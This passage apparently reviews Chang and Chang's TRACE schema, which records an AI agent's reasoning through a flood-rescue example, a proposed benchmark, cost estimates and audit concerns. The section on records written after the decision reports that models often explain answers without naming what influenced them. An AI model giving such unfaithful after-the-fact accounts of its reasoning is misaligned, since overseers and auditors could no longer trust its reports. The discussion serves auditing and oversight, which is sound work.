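| Schools should fund lessons for this reason | Reject | Logs the rejection and a more modest version of the argument |

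A single score for the whole argument would have hidden the difference between the first claim and the other two.

The full list of fields for version 1.0 of the TRACE schema doesn't include one for the critical questions and their answers, although an appendix calls for it. The list also has no separate field for the burden of proof, which an auditor needs to know to interpret an unanswered question.

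### A boat, a drone and a flooded channel

Chang and Chang's second example shows what happens after the program has written a record. Four people are waiting in a flooded block of flats, and a boat could take the short North Channel or the longer South Detour. A prediction program gives the northern plan a success score of 0.92. But the plan's support score, which reflects how well the program's data cover such conditions, is only 0.28. Its out-of-distribution score, which rises as a situation becomes less like the training data, is 0.82. Chang and Chang invented all three numbers for illustration.

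| Record | Claim | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The boat can get through the North Channel in time | Defer: the forecast is unreliable here, and nobody has a current view of the channel | Hold the boat |
| 2 | The drone can inspect the channel and return | Accept | Send the drone, but not the boat |
| 3, revising 1 | The North Channel is passable | Reject: the drone saw debris | Block the northern plan |
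| 4 | The boat can complete the rescue by the South Detour | Accept | Send the boat, with a human commander's approval if required |

The first forecast stays in the record, so an investigator can later see that the system made a confident prediction and why it didn't act on it. A verdict also doesn't dictate an action, because another program could act on evidence that this one classified as too weak if less were at stake.

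A simple limit on the out-of-distribution score would have stopped the boat without schemes, warrants or a record. But the record names the missing observation, so the planner knows what could lift the hold. It also shows which plans depended on the North Channel, so the debris cancels only those. Chang and Chang accept that TRACE may be no better than a simpler check at deciding what to allow, but argue that it explains those decisions better.

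The checks also don't verify that the entries are true. The authors acknowledge that if the prediction program had wrongly reported good support and familiar conditions, the boat would have gone north. If the channel had been clear, four people would have waited for the drone unnecessarily.

### A test that nobody has run

Chang and Chang specify an evaluation but leave it for future work. Their proposed benchmark consists of short passages with records that people have checked. It would measure how often the system accepts bad arguments, and whether the evidence requested in a "defer" verdict resolves the question. They would also compare the eight-stage program with a single model call that fills in the whole record. They say the eight stages are unjustified if the single call does as well at a similar cost.

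The most important test would give two identical agents several weeks of tasks. One would have to keep a TRACE record for everything it stored in memory, while the other could store anything without one. Unless the first agent made fewer mistakes and repeated fewer of them, Chang and Chang would conclude that the schema only stores reasons and doesn't improve the agent's work.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a different system with the same name, which deals with agents' memories. It doesn't test this schema, but it points to a problem that such a test should include. A record can report its source accurately and still be out of date, as when a booking confirmation is authentic but someone has since cancelled the booking. Chang and Chang's system rechecks stored claims when one of their premises fails, but something first has to detect the failure.

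Cost could also decide whether anyone uses the schema. Chang and Chang estimate the average cost per passage as

c₀ + pₐ(c_intake + c_tests) + pₐpₑc_debate

Here c₀ is the amount of resources used to check whether a passage contains an argument, pₐ is the share of passages that do, and pₑ is the share of arguments that go on to a debate between models. Suppose this check uses 1 unit, intake and tests together use 20, and a debate uses 400. If 30% of passages are arguments and 5% of those need a debate, the average is 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 units per passage.

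That estimate suits a program reading ordinary text, most of which isn't argument. An agent needs a record for every lasting change, so pₐ is effectively 1 and the figure rises to 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 units. If half the changes were important enough to debate, the figure would be 221 units. This would push a busy agent toward the single model call, regardless of the benchmark results.

### Records written after the decision

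A program could also fill in every field after an agent had already decided for other reasons. The hint experiments showed that models often explain their answers without mentioning what influenced them. Language models would write much of each record, so the system would partly rely on the kind of reasoning that Chang and Chang distrust. They reply that the form turns a model's output into separate entries, which other programs and people can check.

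They want people to judge the records by how well they improve decisions. A stranger should be able to reach the same verdict from the record alone, and that verdict should change without the decisive evidence. Agents that learn from records should also make fewer mistakes than agents that learn only whether they succeeded.

This is a good answer for the program that held the boat. The program acted on the record, so the record explains the hold even if a model wrote the entries afterwards. The record doesn't explain why the planner proposed those routes.

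Suppose the planner rarely proposes rescues in one district because few examples in its training data came from there. Every plan it proposes could have a sound record, and every decision to clear or hold a boat could be right. But the rule requires records only for lasting changes, so the rescues it never proposed would leave no record. An auditor would have to give the planner the same flood in different districts and compare its proposals to find the pattern.
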